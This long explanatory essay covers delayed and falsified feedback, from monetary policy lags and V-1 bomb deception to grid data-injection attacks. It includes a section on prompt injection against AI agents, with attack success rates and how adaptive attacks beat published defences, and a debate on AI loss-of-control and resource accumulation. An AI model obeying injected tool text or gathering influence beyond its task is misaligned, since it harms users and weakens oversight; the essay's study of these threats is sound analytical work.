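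Training helped most. Long and colleagues used reinforcement learning on simulated games with random demand and scored each order by the costs from that week to the end of the game, which gave the model a signal about the delayed effects of its orders. They trained one model on all four roles. When they instead trained a separate model for each role on that role's costs alone, the variation fell only slightly.

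Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseBench*, gave the agent only the retailer's role. Demand jumps from 100 to 400 units in week 2, and the other three stages follow fixed rules that the agent doesn't know. Each week, those stages order enough to close the whole stock gap without counting goods already on order, so they probably over-order much as the unstable factory player did. Yang and colleagues tested up to nine ways of building an agent around each of four models.

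| Model | One step-by-step answer per decision | Best method | Worst method |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 25,400 | 19,400 | 56,100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53,600 | 30,900 | 54,700 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 46,700 | 29,900 | 46,700 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21,200 | 19,900 | 46,700 |

The best method for DeepSeek-V3, in which several copies of the model discuss each decision, was the worst for GPT-4.1. DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched or beat DeepSeek-V3 on every category of static business questions, but with the simplest method its cost in the game was nearly twice as high. Five of the seven methods gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro the same total of 46,700, a figure that also occurs for two other models. This suggests that the agents followed the same rigid ordering pattern, though Yang and colleagues don't discuss it. They also report no human or optimal score, so it is unclear how good even the lowest cost is.

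### Long and variable lags

Governments and central banks face delays of months or years. Economists distinguish the inside lag, the time until policymakers notice a problem and act, from the outside lag, the time until the action affects the economy.

The inside lag can last longer than the problem. The committee that dates American recessions announced on 1 December 2008 that one had begun in December 2007. Legislation adds to the delay in fiscal policy (government spending and taxes). In July 1976, the US Congress overrode a veto to fund public works and create jobs, 16 months after the recession had ended. Unemployment was still above 7%, so the money may still have been useful. Taxes that fall when incomes fall, and unemployment benefits that rise with job losses, avoid most of this delay because nobody has to make a new decision.

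Milton Friedman made "long and variable lags" a standard phrase in discussions of monetary policy. In *A Program for Monetary Stability* (1960), he reported that growth in the money supply peaked on average about 16 months before business activity did, with a lead ranging from 6 to 29 months. Critics objected that comparing a growth rate with a level exaggerates the lag. In any regular cycle, a quantity's growth rate peaks a quarter of a cycle before its level does, so money growth would peak before business activity even if money affected the economy immediately.

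Later estimates of the lag are also long. Havranek and Rusnak (2013), in *Transmission Lags of Monetary Policy*, combined 67 studies and found that prices took an average of 29 months to reach their lowest point after a central bank raised interest rates. The lag was 25 to 50 months in developed economies and 10 to 20 months in countries that had recently moved from central planning to markets. Doh and Foerster, economists at the US Federal Reserve, argued in 2022 that lags had probably shortened since 2009, with the largest effect on inflation coming after perhaps a year, though their estimate was very uncertain. One reason is that central banks now announce their intentions, so markets react before the rate changes.

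The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, and US consumer price inflation fell from 9.1% in June 2022 to 3.0% a year later. That is consistent with a short lag between rate rises and their effect on inflation, but supply chains were also recovering from the pandemic, so the episode did not settle how long the lag is.

### When stabilising policy destabilises

Friedman worked out in a 1953 essay, *The Effects of a Full-Employment Policy on Economic Stability*, how well timed a policy must be to do any good. Let $X$ be the fluctuation in national income without the policy and $Y$ the policy's effect, with standard deviations $\sigma_X$ and $\sigma_Y$ and correlation $\rho$. The variance of the result is

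$$\sigma_Z^2 = \sigma_X^2 + \sigma_Y^2 + 2\rho\,\sigma_X\sigma_Y$$

so the policy reduces fluctuations only if

$$\rho < -\frac{\sigma_Y}{2\,\sigma_X}$$

A policy whose effects are as large as the fluctuations it is meant to counter reduces them only if the correlation between the two is below $-0.5$. If its effects are unrelated to the cycle, it makes the economy less stable.

A simple case converts this into months. Suppose the economy follows a regular five-year cycle and the policy pushes against it with a delay.

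| Delay | Correlation ($\rho$) | Swings left with a full-sized policy | Best policy size | Swings left at the best size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | −1 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 5 months | −0.87 | 52% | 87% | 50% |
| 10 months | −0.5 | 100% | 50% | 87% |
| 15 months | 0 | 141% | none | 100% |
| 30 months | +1 | 200% | none | 100% |

A full-sized policy that acts ten months late achieves nothing, and at 15 months no policy of this kind helps. Real cycles are irregular, and a rate change takes effect gradually rather than in one month. The table's most important simplification is that policymakers respond only to the present. A central bank that could forecast the economy 15 months ahead could cancel a 15-month lag, but the result would then depend on the accuracy of the forecast.

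### Smaller corrections

The easiest remedy for a delay is to make smaller corrections. With a delay of two steps, removing 15% of the observed error at each step works, but removing 80% doesn't. Smaller corrections take longer to remove the error, however. At a delay of ten steps, even the best fixed share leaves 91% of the error after each step, so the error takes about seven steps to halve once the corrections take effect, and new errors keep arriving during that time.

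William Brainard gave a separate reason for caution in *Uncertainty and the Effectiveness of Policy* (1967). Suppose a policymaker wants to close a gap $G$, and each unit of policy closes $a$ units of it, but the policymaker knows only that $a$ has mean $\bar{a}$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. A policy of size $P$ leaves an expected squared gap of $(G - \bar{a}P)^2 + \sigma^2P^2$. This is lowest when the policy closes, on average, a share of the gap equal to

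$$\frac{1}{1 + (\sigma/\bar{a})^2}$$

If the standard deviation of a policy's effect is half its mean, the policymaker should aim to close 80% of the gap to the target, and if the two are equal, only half. But Söderström showed in 2002 that a stronger response can be best when a central bank doesn't know how persistent inflation is, because persistent inflation does harm if the bank lets it build up.

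Friedman proposed abandoning corrections altogether and letting the money supply grow at a constant rate. In control terms, this is an open-loop plan. It works better than feedback if information arrives late enough, but it relies on a model in which spending follows the money supply. That relationship became unstable in the 1980s, and central banks gave up on money targets.

### Counting what is already on the way

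An agent that remembers its own recent actions can do better than slow down. For the shop, the present gap equals the last gap it saw minus all the corrections $u$ it has made since:

$$\hat{x}(t) = x(t-d) - \sum_{i=1}^{d} u(t-i)$$

If the shop removes a share $k$ of $\hat{x}$ instead of the old figure, the delay drops out of the equation and any $k$ below 2 is stable again. This corresponds to $\beta = 1$ in the beer game. The game's players had the information they needed to do this, since they knew their own orders and deliveries.

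The calculation needs the right delay. Suppose the true delay is two steps and the shop closes the whole estimated gap at every step. If it believes the delay is one step or three, its swings grow without limit. If it closes only half the estimated gap each time, both mistakes are harmless in the long run. In the beer game, the delay also depends on the players, because when everybody orders more, suppliers run out and deliveries take longer.

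Late stock figures don't include errors that arose during the delay. If a disturbance of up to $w$ changes the stock at every step, a shop that fully corrects using current figures is never off by more than $w$, while one using figures $d$ steps old can be off by $(d+1)\,w$.

### Predicting the present from a model

If a system also changes on its own, the agent needs a model of how it changes. In 1957 the engineer Otto Smith proposed a controller, now called the Smith predictor, that runs a model of the process without the delay and bases its actions on the model's output. It also runs a delayed copy of the model, compares its output with the real measurement when that arrives, and uses the difference to adjust its estimate. In a chemical plant where liquid takes minutes to flow to the sensor, the controller can act as if the sensor were at the start of the pipe.

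A. W. Phillips, an economist who had trained as an engineer, analysed a cruder form of prediction in *Stabilisation Policy in a Closed Economy* (1954). In his model of an economy with lags, a policy proportional to the current shortfall in output never fully closed the gap. Adding a response to the accumulated shortfall closed it but tended to cause cycles. Adding a response to the shortfall's rate of change damped the cycles, because the policy eased off while the gap was still closing. However, economic figures are noisy, and their rates of change are even noisier.

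Predicting the present from old measurements amounts to open-loop planning over the length of the delay, so errors compound during that time. In the balanced-pole example, correcting from fresh measurements kept gusts of at most $w$ each from adding up to more than $2w$. If the measurements are ten steps old, the gusts that the person hasn't seen yet can add up to $16w$, and no calculation can correct for them. The effect of errors in the model also grows with the delay. If the true growth is 12% per step and the model assumes 10%, the model underestimates the effect of an old tilt by 17% at a delay of ten steps and by 59% at a delay of 50. Replanning still limits the damage, because errors compound only over the delay and not over the whole task. But the delay sets a minimum size for the errors, and on an unstable system that minimum rises exponentially with the delay.

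Central banks use forecasts in much the same way, over one to three years. In December 2021, Federal Reserve policymakers' median forecasts were for inflation, by their preferred measure, to fall to 2.6% by the end of 2022 with an interest rate of about 0.9%. Inflation ended the year above 5%, and by then they had raised the rate to more than 4%.

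## Adversaries who deny, delay or falsify feedback

A central bank's figures are late because collecting them takes time. In a conflict, an opponent who knows that an agent uses feedback to correct its course may deliberately hide the results, delay them, or replace them with false ones.

### Why false feedback can be worse than none

British forces hid feedback from German bombers in 1940. The crews navigated at night by radio beams that crossed over the target, in an area little more than half a mile wide over London. R. V. Jones, who ran scientific intelligence for the British air staff, described the countermeasures in a 1947 lecture, which the CIA reprinted as *Scientific Intelligence*. Jammers disrupted the beams, and many bombs meant for London fell in open country. Jamming is easy to notice, though, and the Germans switched to a more accurate beam system, which the British failed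 to jam properly until almost the end of the year. (Jones also repeats a story that for over two months nobody dared tell Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, about the jamming.)

An adversary who slows feedback does the same harm as a natural delay, because the agent corrects for a situation that has passed. With false feedback, by contrast, the agent has no obvious reason to stop correcting, and each correction can take it further from the target.

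Suppose a gunner's bombs fall 5 km short of the target on average, in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 km. The enemy controls the gunner's only observers and lets them report only the bombs that land beyond the target. After each batch, the gunner corrects the aim by the full average error in the reports.

| Corrections so far | Bombs actually fall, on average | Reports put the average at | Share of bombs reported |
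|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 km short | 6.4 km too far | 31% |
| 1 | 11.4 km short | 5.0 km too far | 13% |
| 2 | 16.4 km short | 4.2 km too far | 5% |
| 3 | 20.6 km short | | |

With no reports, the gunner would have stayed 5 km short. Every report in the example is true, and the adversary deceives the gunner only by controlling which ones arrive.

False feedback does harm when the agent overestimates its reliability. A gunner who correctly judged how likely a report was to be true would not be harmed, because they could ignore a channel that was probably false. If following a true report helps as much as following a false one hurts, the gunner should follow a report only if it is more likely true than false, and do the opposite if it is more likely false. An enemy who always lies therefore reveals the truth, so a deceiver has to mix in a lot of accurate information.

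### Where the flying bombs fell

Between June 1944 and March 1945, Germany launched 10,386 V-1 flying bombs at Britain. These were small pilotless aircraft with a crude guidance system. *The V1 (Flying Bomb) attack on London (1944–1945)* (Evans and Delaney, 2018) reports that 2,420 of them exploded in the London region. The launch crews in France could not see where their bombs landed, so German intelligence asked its agents in Britain.

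British intelligence controlled those agents. The most trusted was Juan Pujol, a Spaniard codenamed Garbo, who by the spring of 1944 had invented a network of 14 agents and 11 contacts. On 17 June, just after the first heavy V-1 attack, his German controllers applied for an Iron Cross for him.

The agents could not make up the locations, because if a bomb hit St Paul's Cathedral, the Germans would soon hear of it and stop trusting an agent who had placed it elsewhere. Most bombs were falling two or three miles short of Trafalgar Square, so the British planned to exaggerate the number that fell to the north and west and say little about those in the south and east. The Germans would then think they were overshooting and shorten the range. Much like the observers in the example, Garbo reported accurately but only on bombs that fell to the north-west, according to telescoper.blog's *Doodlebug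 Summer* (2014).

The Cabinet first rejected the plan because ministers did not want to be responsible for directing bombs at particular districts. The officers got permission only in mid-August, about two weeks before the launches from France ended. Ostro, an agent the British did not control, was also sending the Germans almost entirely false reports, which the Germans believed. The British plotted his reports on a map and adjusted their own so that the overall average came out where they wanted it.

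When V-2 rockets began to arrive in September, the Germans could calculate when each one would land, so falsifying the times of impacts became more useful than falsifying the locations. The agents reported real hits in central London but gave the times of rockets that had fallen five to eight miles short. A launch crew would then conclude that the settings for a rocket that had fallen short were correct.

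### What the deception achieved

The V-1s were already falling south of central London before any report could have influenced the crews. On 15 and 16 June, in the first heavy attack, more than two thirds of the bombs that reached Greater London fell south of the Thames, according to *The Flying Bomb*, a chapter of the British official history. For 2,111 bombs that landed between 22 June and 31 August, British analysts put the average point of impact in Dulwich, 5.6 km south of Tower Bridge, which is usually assumed to have been the aiming point.

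Evans and Delaney conclude that the deception did not significantly change where the bombs fell. An error of 5.6 km is less than 4% of the distance flown, within the guidance system's specifications. German missile officers later said they had never changed the aiming points. Nobody has found a primary record of those aiming points in the British archives, so it is also possible that the crews aimed at Dulwich.

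The officers' statement does not show that the deception failed. Under the mid-August directive, the British were to confirm the enemy's belief that he had no need to lengthen his range. A crew that believed this would have left its aim unchanged, as would a crew that ignored all reports. The impact map would therefore look the same whether the deception succeeded or the bombardment was open-loop.

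The best evidence that the false reports mattered comes from captured German records. Some V-1s carried radio transmitters, which let the Germans plot where they landed. In his memoir, *Most Secret War* (1978), Jones describes a map that the Allies captured at the headquarters of the regiment that launched the bombs. The agents' reports clustered in central London and to the west, while the radio plots lay mainly to the south and correctly showed that the bombs were falling short. A note in the regiment's files declared the agents particularly reliable and concluded that the radio method must be at fault. Jones had not known about the transmitters when the British planned the deception.

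The radio data could have been enough to reveal the error. About half the bombs landed within 12 km of the average point, so roughly a dozen accurate plots would have shown that the average was 5.6 km off target. Correcting this would have brought only a moderate gain, because with scatter that wide, a 5.6 km error lowers the density of bombs at the target by about 14%. The error still mattered because the inner boroughs north of the river had about 50% more residents per square kilometre than those to the south.

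The V-2 deception probably had a larger effect. In the four weeks from 20 January 1945, the average point of impact moved east by about two miles a week and ended well outside the London region. The officers who ran the deception claimed credit for the shift, although nobody can say where the rockets would have landed without it.

### False readings that agree with one another

The German regiment noticed that its sources disagreed but discarded the wrong one. Automatic systems can make the same mistake, or an attacker can make their sources agree. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2011), a longer version of a 2009 paper, shows how an attacker could do this in a power grid.

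A control centre cannot measure everything it needs to know about a grid, so it estimates the rest from meters. Let $x$ be a list of $n$ unknown quantities, such as voltage angles, and $z$ a list of $m$ meter readings. In a simplified linear model,

$$z = Hx + e$$

where the matrix $H$ follows from the layout and electrical properties of the grid, and $e$ is random meter error. The software finds the estimate $\hat{x}$ that fits the readings best. It then calculates the readings that $\hat{x}$ would produce and raises an alarm if they differ too much from the real ones:

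$$\lVert z - H\hat{x} \rVert > \tau$$

This residual test catches faulty meters well because there are more meters than unknowns, and a single wrong reading conflicts with the rest.

Now suppose an attacker adds $a = Hc$ to the readings, where $c$ is any list of errors the attacker would like to cause. The control centre receives

$$z + Hc = H(x + c) + e$$

These are the readings the grid would produce in the state $x + c$ with the same meter errors. The estimate shifts by $c$ and the residual doesn't change, so a set of readings that passed the test still passes.

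In a small example with two unknowns, one meter measures $x_1$, a second measures $x_2$, and a third measures the difference $x_1 - x_2$. If the true values are 10 and 4, the readings are 10, 4 and 6. An attacker who raises only the first reading to 13 causes a conflict, since 13 minus 4 is not 6. If the attacker also raises the third reading to 9, the readings agree and the software accepts 13 and 4.

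Adding one accurate meter may not help. If a fourth meter also measures $x_1$ and correctly shows 10, the best fit is 11.8 and 3.4, and the accurate reading is the furthest from its predicted value. A common procedure removes the reading with the largest normalised residual and runs the test again. Here it removes the accurate meter, and the other three then agree perfectly on the false state. Something similar happened to the radio transmitters, because several agents under one controller outweighed them.

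The attacker needs to know $H$, which normally only the control centre knows and which changes often with maintenance and equipment failures. The attacker also needs access to the right meters, many of them in guarded substations, though the number can be small. In simulations of a standard test grid with 300 nodes and 1,122 meters, putting a chosen error into one chosen quantity usually required control of 10 meters. An attacker who controls any set of more than $m - n$ meters can always find an attack that passes.

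The defence is to protect some of the meters so well that nobody can change their readings. An attack must then leave those readings unchanged, and if they are enough to determine $x$, the only $c$ that does so is zero. In the three-meter example, protecting any two meters is enough. In general, complete protection takes at least $n$ well-chosen meters, or roughly 300 of the 1,122 in the test grid. Even protecting fewer meters forces the attacker to change more of the others.

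Liu and colleagues point out that real grids, especially large ones, are not exactly linear, and that experienced operators might notice something odd. The harm from the false estimate also depends on what the control centre uses it for.

The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, used a simpler method against Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It drove centrifuges at damaging speeds while sending the monitoring systems readings it had recorded during normal operation. Such a replay needs no model of the plant, because the recorded readings are real and already consistent with one another. In December 2010 the Institute for Science and International Security estimated that the attack might have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. Ivanka Barzashka later argued that it had not set back the enrichment programme much.

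### Acting faster than an opponent can respond

An opponent can also make feedback obsolete without tampering with it. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, developed this idea in briefings from the 1970s onwards. He described fighting as a cycle of observing, orienting (interpreting the observations), deciding and acting, now known as the OODA loop. A side that goes through the cycle faster changes the situation before the other side has finished responding to the last change, so the slower side's actions become increasingly inappropriate.

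For example, an attacker moves back and forth between two gates at regular intervals. A guard goes to the attacker's last reported location, but the reports are six hours old.

| Attacker changes gates every | Time the guard spends at the wrong gate |
|---|---|
| 24 hours | 25% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 6 hours | 100% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 3 hours | 0% |

A guard who ignored the reports and picked gates at random would be wrong half the time, so accurate but late reports are worse than none when the attacker switches gates every six hours. If the attacker switches every three hours, the attacker is back at the reported gate by the time the report arrives. Switching faster therefore helps the attacker only if the switches are also unpredictable. If the attacker picks gates at random, the guard will be right half the time whatever the guard does.

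Critics of Boyd's loop dispute both its description of how armies work and the history behind it. Jim Storr, a former British officer, argues in *The Human Face of War* (2009) that armies observe, interpret and act all the time but make decisions only occasionally, so a repeating cycle describes them poorly. Stephen Robinson's *The Blind Strategist* (2021) claims that Boyd relied on self-serving accounts by German generals from the Second World War. Supporters often cite the success of American F-86 fighters in Korea, whose pilots could see out better and change manoeuvres faster than MiG-15 pilots. But later estimates put the American kill ratio far below the claimed ten to one, and pilot training explains part of the advantage. Frans Osinga, who wrote a study of Boyd's ideas, replies that Boyd cared more about good interpretation than raw speed.

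The interpretation step matters because a side that acts faster also decides with less information. If it acts before its own feedback arrives, it is running open-loop too, and it gains only if the lack of feedback hurts its opponent more.

### AI agents and hostile tool results

AI agents learn about the world mostly through the results of their tools, such as web pages, emails and files, and other people can write some of that text. An adversary can use it to state something false, or to plant instructions that the agent follows as if its user had given them. The second attack is called prompt injection.

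The closest evidence on false values comes from PlanBench-XL, where agents often missed silent tool failures. No adversary chose the wrong values in that benchmark, so a careful deceiver would probably fool agents more often.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti et al., 2024) tested agents against prompt injection, using 97 everyday tasks, such as managing emails or a bank account, and 629 security tests. Attacks succeeded against the best agents in less than 25% of cases, and in 8% when a separate detector screened the tool results.

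Newer models resist attacks much better, but repeated attempts still often succeed. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that single attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on a test by the security company Gray Swan. The rate rose to 33.6% when the attacker could make 10 attempts and to 63.0% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, these figures would have been about 38% and 99%, which suggests that some situations are much harder to exploit than others.

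Defences also perform better in their own evaluations than against an opponent who adapts. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. The papers introducing most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks tailored to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

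### The costs of deceiving an agent that checks

Deception has weaknesses that partly answer these worries, including the amount of work it takes. Garbo spent six to eight hours a day on his letters and messages, and by August 1944 his invented network had sent about 400 secret letters and 2,000 long radio messages. Another agent in the V-bomb deception, codenamed Rover, had a British radio operator who imitated his style of sending Morse code. When that operator died, a second one had to imitate the first, and the British explained the two-month gap by telling the Germans that a lorry had run Rover over.

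False feedback also has to agree with everything else the deceived side can learn. London evening papers nearly exposed the V-1 deception by printing maps of where bombs had fallen. In the gunner example, the drop in reports would also have been suspicious, since the observers covered 31% of the bombs at first and only 5% two corrections later.

Independent sources make an agent much harder to deceive if it weights them correctly. Ten spies under one controller are worth no more than one. Similarly, extra votes from a single model add little when the votes share the same errors. A source that is hard to fake, such as a bomb's own radio signal, deserves more weight than a trusted person whom the enemy might have caught. Jones advised intelligence officers to recheck the other evidence when it conflicts with an expert's opinion, and then to question the expert as they would any other source.

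An agent can also test its feedback by acting and checking whether the reports change as they should. The gunner's first correction moved the bombs by 6.4 km, but the average in the reports moved by only 1.4 km, which should have raised suspicion. Mo and Sinopoli proposed a similar test for replayed readings in *Secure Control against Replay Attacks* (2009). The controller adds small random changes to its commands and checks that the readings respond to them, which replayed readings would not. These changes make control slightly worse even when nobody is attacking.

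Suspicion can also do harm. In November 1939 an anonymous informant in Oslo sent the British a report on German rockets, radar and other weapons. The report was largely correct, but many people argued that it was a plant because no one person could have known so much. Jones trusted it, which helped him prepare months in advance for a new German beam system. An opponent known for deception can therefore make an agent doubt true feedback without sending anything false.

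The effort that deception takes protects AI agents less than it would have protected the Germans, because one hostile web page can reach every agent that opens it, and an attacker can rehearse on the same model in private until something works. Developers can instead limit what a tool result can change. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti and colleagues, describes a system in which one model writes the plan as a program from the user's request alone, before either model reads untrusted text. A second model, which cannot use tools, extracts the necessary values from that text, and the surrounding software checks where each value came from before an action uses it. The system completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended one. It blocks hostile instructions by giving up part of the feedback loop, so the agent cannot revise its plan even when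 an honest email gives it a good reason to. The system also cannot check whether a value in the email is true.

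## Strategy over months and years

People usually argue for replanning in tasks that last months or years, such as running a company, governing a country or fighting a war. Few steps in these tasks end with a clear test. Generals, officials and managers argued about how far ahead to plan long before AI researchers did, and many of them favoured replanning.

### Plans that change on the way

Helmuth von Moltke, who led the Prussian general staff from 1857 to 1888, wrote that no plan is certain beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. In late August 1870 his armies were marching towards Paris when reports, some from newspapers, suggested that a French army was heading for the besieged fortress of Metz. He turned his troops north, and within about a week they had surrounded that army at Sedan and captured it along with the French emperor.

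Moltke still planned some things in great detail, especially those that were hard to reverse. His staff prepared the railway timetables for assembling the armies long in advance, because he thought a mistake in the first assembly could hardly be corrected during the campaign.

The political scientist Charles Lindblom made a similar case for government in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959). Officials can't list every option and calculate all its consequences, so they compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, try one, and adjust. He considered this sound because small changes resemble earlier ones, which makes their effects easier to predict, and because officials can quickly reverse a change that goes wrong. Yehezkel Dror replied in 1964 that this works only if present policy is broadly satisfactory and if the problems and the means of dealing with them change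 slowly. Otherwise small improvements can lead to a dead end, as they did for the hiker who took the gully.

In business, Henry Mintzberg distinguished the strategy that managers intend from the one that emerges from their actions. Honda is the standard example. According to interviews that Richard Pascale published in 1984, Honda's managers went to California in 1959 to sell large motorcycles, which broke down on long American roads. They had been riding small 50 cc machines on errands, and these attracted so much interest that the managers began selling them instead. By 1964 nearly half the motorcycles sold in the United States were Hondas. An earlier consultants' report had attributed this success to a deliberate strategy of low costs through mass production. Pascale's interviews took place about twenty years after the events, and Honda's efficient factories probably mattered too, but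 the managers did change their plan in response to early interest in the small machines.

### Holding on through bad results

Some strategies work only if people keep to them while the intermediate results look bad. When Paul Volcker became chair of the US Federal Reserve in August 1979, inflation was almost 12%. The Fed tightened policy, and the interest rate that banks charge each other overnight passed 17% in April 1980. The economy then fell into recession, and the Fed let the rate drop to about 9% by July. At the end of the year inflation was still above 12%, so the Fed had to tighten again.

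The second time, the Fed kept policy tight through a deeper recession until the summer of 1982. Unemployment reached 10.8% late that year, the highest since the 1930s, but inflation fell below 4%. Expectations probably played a part, because firms and workers who expect a central bank to give in have reason to keep raising prices and wages, and the Fed had given in before.

Replanning does not rule out such persistence. Suppose half of all strategies of a certain kind work, and that 90% of those that work and all of those that fail lose money in the first year. A first-year loss then lowers the chance that a strategy works only from 50% to 47%. A manager who replans with the right probabilities keeps the strategy. Dropping every strategy that loses money in the first year would eliminate 90% of the ones that work.

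The manager therefore needs to know which bad results are informative. People tend to remember the cases where persistence worked, but many governments and firms have stuck with failing strategies for years with the same justification, and at the time they may have looked much like Volcker's Fed.

### The case against superhuman strategists

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue in their 2022 essay that the uncertainty of the future limits what AI can gain from strategy. They dispute the loss-of-control scenario, in which AI systems with long-term goals of their own overpower humanity. They accept that somebody may build an AI that plans over years. But the scenario also assumes that in several key fields only AIs with long-term goals will be powerful, which they doubt. If that assumption is false, a long-term AI has to compete against people who use short-term AIs, which produce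 software, designs or research that others can judge on its own merits.

Their main claim is that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns as the horizon grows. A sophisticated model predicts next week's weather much better than a simple rule, but far enough ahead neither does better than the seasonal average. If small forecast errors double every two days, measurements 1,000 times as accurate extend the forecast by only about 20 days.

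Barak and Edelman support the claim with scores from the Swedish army's entrance exams. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored 0.85 standard deviations above the average man, while doctors scored 1.2 above. If the ability to process information were the key to leadership, they argue, leaders should come from the top 0.1%.

Training is another obstacle. If an agent gets a reward only at the end, and any step can lead to a dead end, the share of attempts that give a useful signal shrinks exponentially with the number of steps, like the success rate of a blind plan. Correct scores along the way would make this obstacle much smaller. Barak and Edelman expect developers to train powerful systems mostly on short-term objectives, and they see no reason why such training would reliably produce long-term goals unconnected to those objectives.

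They illustrate the difference with two ways of using AI to run a company. An AI adviser recommends decisions and explains how each would improve something people can measure, such as revenue or market share. An AI chief executive follows a strategy that nobody can justify step by step, like a queen sacrifice in chess that makes sense only after analyzing thousands of variations. They see little evidence that such strategies succeed in an unpredictable world, and they doubt that a board would trust an AI chief executive that used one.

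### Objections to the essay

In a reply to Barak and Edelman's essay, Paul Christiano agreed that AI would probably have its comparative advantage in short-term, well-defined decisions. But he thought the data on chief executives showed almost nothing, because intelligence tests measure only part of cognitive ability, experience matters a great deal, and companies don't always choose the best person. Edelman conceded that the data might be the weakest point of the essay.

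The data are consistent with intelligence helping leaders. If companies chose exactly the best one in a thousand men for the job, and those men scored 0.85 standard deviations above average, the correlation between test score and ability to lead would be about 0.25, a modest effect within the human range. This isn't evidence about an AI far outside that range, because nobody knows whether the relationship continues there.

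Vanessa Kosoy objected that the argument from chaos applies to systems that settle into a fixed range of states, as weather does. Wealth and technology have grown for centuries without settling, so an agent that can't predict any particular event in 2040 may still know what to build up before then. Barak answered that the growth trend is the predictable part and a simple rule captures it, while complicated rules are more sensitive to the noise around it. Kosoy replied that processes run on many timescales, so a planner can start from the slow ones and work back to the fast ones.

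Other replies were about how much foresight an agent needs. One commenter pointed out that an agent often needs to be only one step ahead of an opponent, for example by forecasting the weather a day further than the enemy can. Another, on the Alignment Forum copy of the post by Barak and Edelman, thought that the skill needed for the best possible forecast keeps rising with the horizon, but that extra intelligence helps most at middle distances, because everyone forecasts well close to the present and nobody can far ahead. This commenter accepts most of the essay's practical point about very long plans, but a middle distance could still be months or years.

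### What replanning does to the essay

Barak and Edelman mostly compare agents by how well they can plan ahead. A strategist who replans needs less foresight, as Barak accepted in the discussion. He expected an AI that worked alone for long periods to consist of parts that each make progress people can understand, much as a self-driving car would get from New York to Los Angeles by driving from one point to the next. On this view, people can supervise the parts.

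Replanning can also make an AI with short-term goals look as if it has long-term ones. One commenter described such an agent, which writes the best long-term plan it can, carries out the first step, and repeats. This is receding-horizon control. The same commenter suggested that an agent that can't predict the future could accumulate money and influence, which are useful for almost any goal. In control theory terms, these resources can stand in for the value of the state where a plan ends. The commenter thought that planning no better than a human's might be enough for this. Edelman replied that people with short-term AIs could do the same, so coordination and deterrence might work against both.

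Chaos affects an agent differently if it keeps correcting. With the forecast whose errors double every two days, an agent that measures and corrects every day lets an error grow by a factor of only 1.4 between corrections. An agent that corrects every two weeks lets it grow by a factor of 128, and would need measurements about 90 times as accurate to do as well. Fast correction is therefore very valuable under the same conditions that make foresight nearly worthless, and AI systems can observe and decide much faster than people.

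This advantage depends on how quickly the world responds. The table uses invented but plausible times and assumes that the AI decides instantly.

| Decision | Time until the result is visible | Time people take to decide | How much faster the AI's whole cycle is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bids for online advertisements | 1 hour | 1 day | 25 times |
| Price of a monthly subscription | 30 days | 7 days | 1.2 times |
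| Building a factory | 3 years | 3 months | 1.1 times |

Barak and Edelman could reply that companies will hand the fast cycles to short-term AIs, keep the slow ones for people, and lose little by doing so. That seems right for most decisions people call strategy, but less convincing when an opponent can force a fast contest, as in a cyberattack.

AI could also have the advantage of observing more. One commenter estimated that an AI running Amazon could take in about 7.5 orders of magnitude more data than Jeff Bezos could read, including a record of every user's behaviour. If short-term AIs summarise those data for a human chief executive, the person is a bottleneck. If the AIs' analysis already determines the decision, the company has in effect combined short-term AIs into a long-term planner. The commenter found it very hard to believe that a central decision-maker with even 100 times as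 much information would gain nothing.

### Running a company for 500 days

Testing these claims on real companies would take years, so researchers use simulated ones. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) has AI agents run a fictional subscription-software company for 500 simulated days. The company starts with 1 million dollars and no customers. The agent's score is the company's cash on the last day, and the simulation ends early if cash falls below zero. The agent writes programs that use 34 tools, for example to set prices, buy advertising, fund research or negotiate with large customers. It can take any number of turns in each simulated week.

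Customers belong to 26 groups. Each customer has a price limit and a minimum quality that rises with the price, and subscribes only if the product meets both. The agent sees none of this and has to infer satisfaction from cancellations, support requests, revenue and posts on a simulated social network.

The effects of the agent's decisions arrive late. Customers reconsider on their monthly billing day, so the cancellations from a drop in quality are spread over about four weekly decisions. Unhappy customers damage the company's reputation, which later reduces the number of new customers. Research costs money immediately but finishes at an uncertain time. When the agent improves the product, a competitor raises customers' expectations by 20% to 50% of the improvement.

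Chen and colleagues ran 16 models three times each at their highest reasoning setting. Some of the results were as follows.

| Agent | Cash at the end of the best run | Bankrupt runs | Average days survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 | 462 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 | 294 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 | 378 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $365,000 | 0 of 3 | 500 |
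| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $75,000 | 0 of 3 | 500 |
| GPT-5.5 | $33,000 | 2 of 3 | 401 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | none | 3 of 3 | 136 |
| Fixed rule | $15.8 million | | 500 |

Only the first three models ended any run with more money than they started with, and each also went bankrupt at least once. Three others, including Qwen 3.7 Max and Gemini 3.5 Flash, never went bankrupt but lost most of their money. Of the 48 runs, 25 ended in bankruptcy. All runs used the same random seed, which keeps much of the simulated world the same from run to run, so GPT-5.6 Sol's own choices probably explain most of the gap between its best run and its two bankruptcies around day 190.

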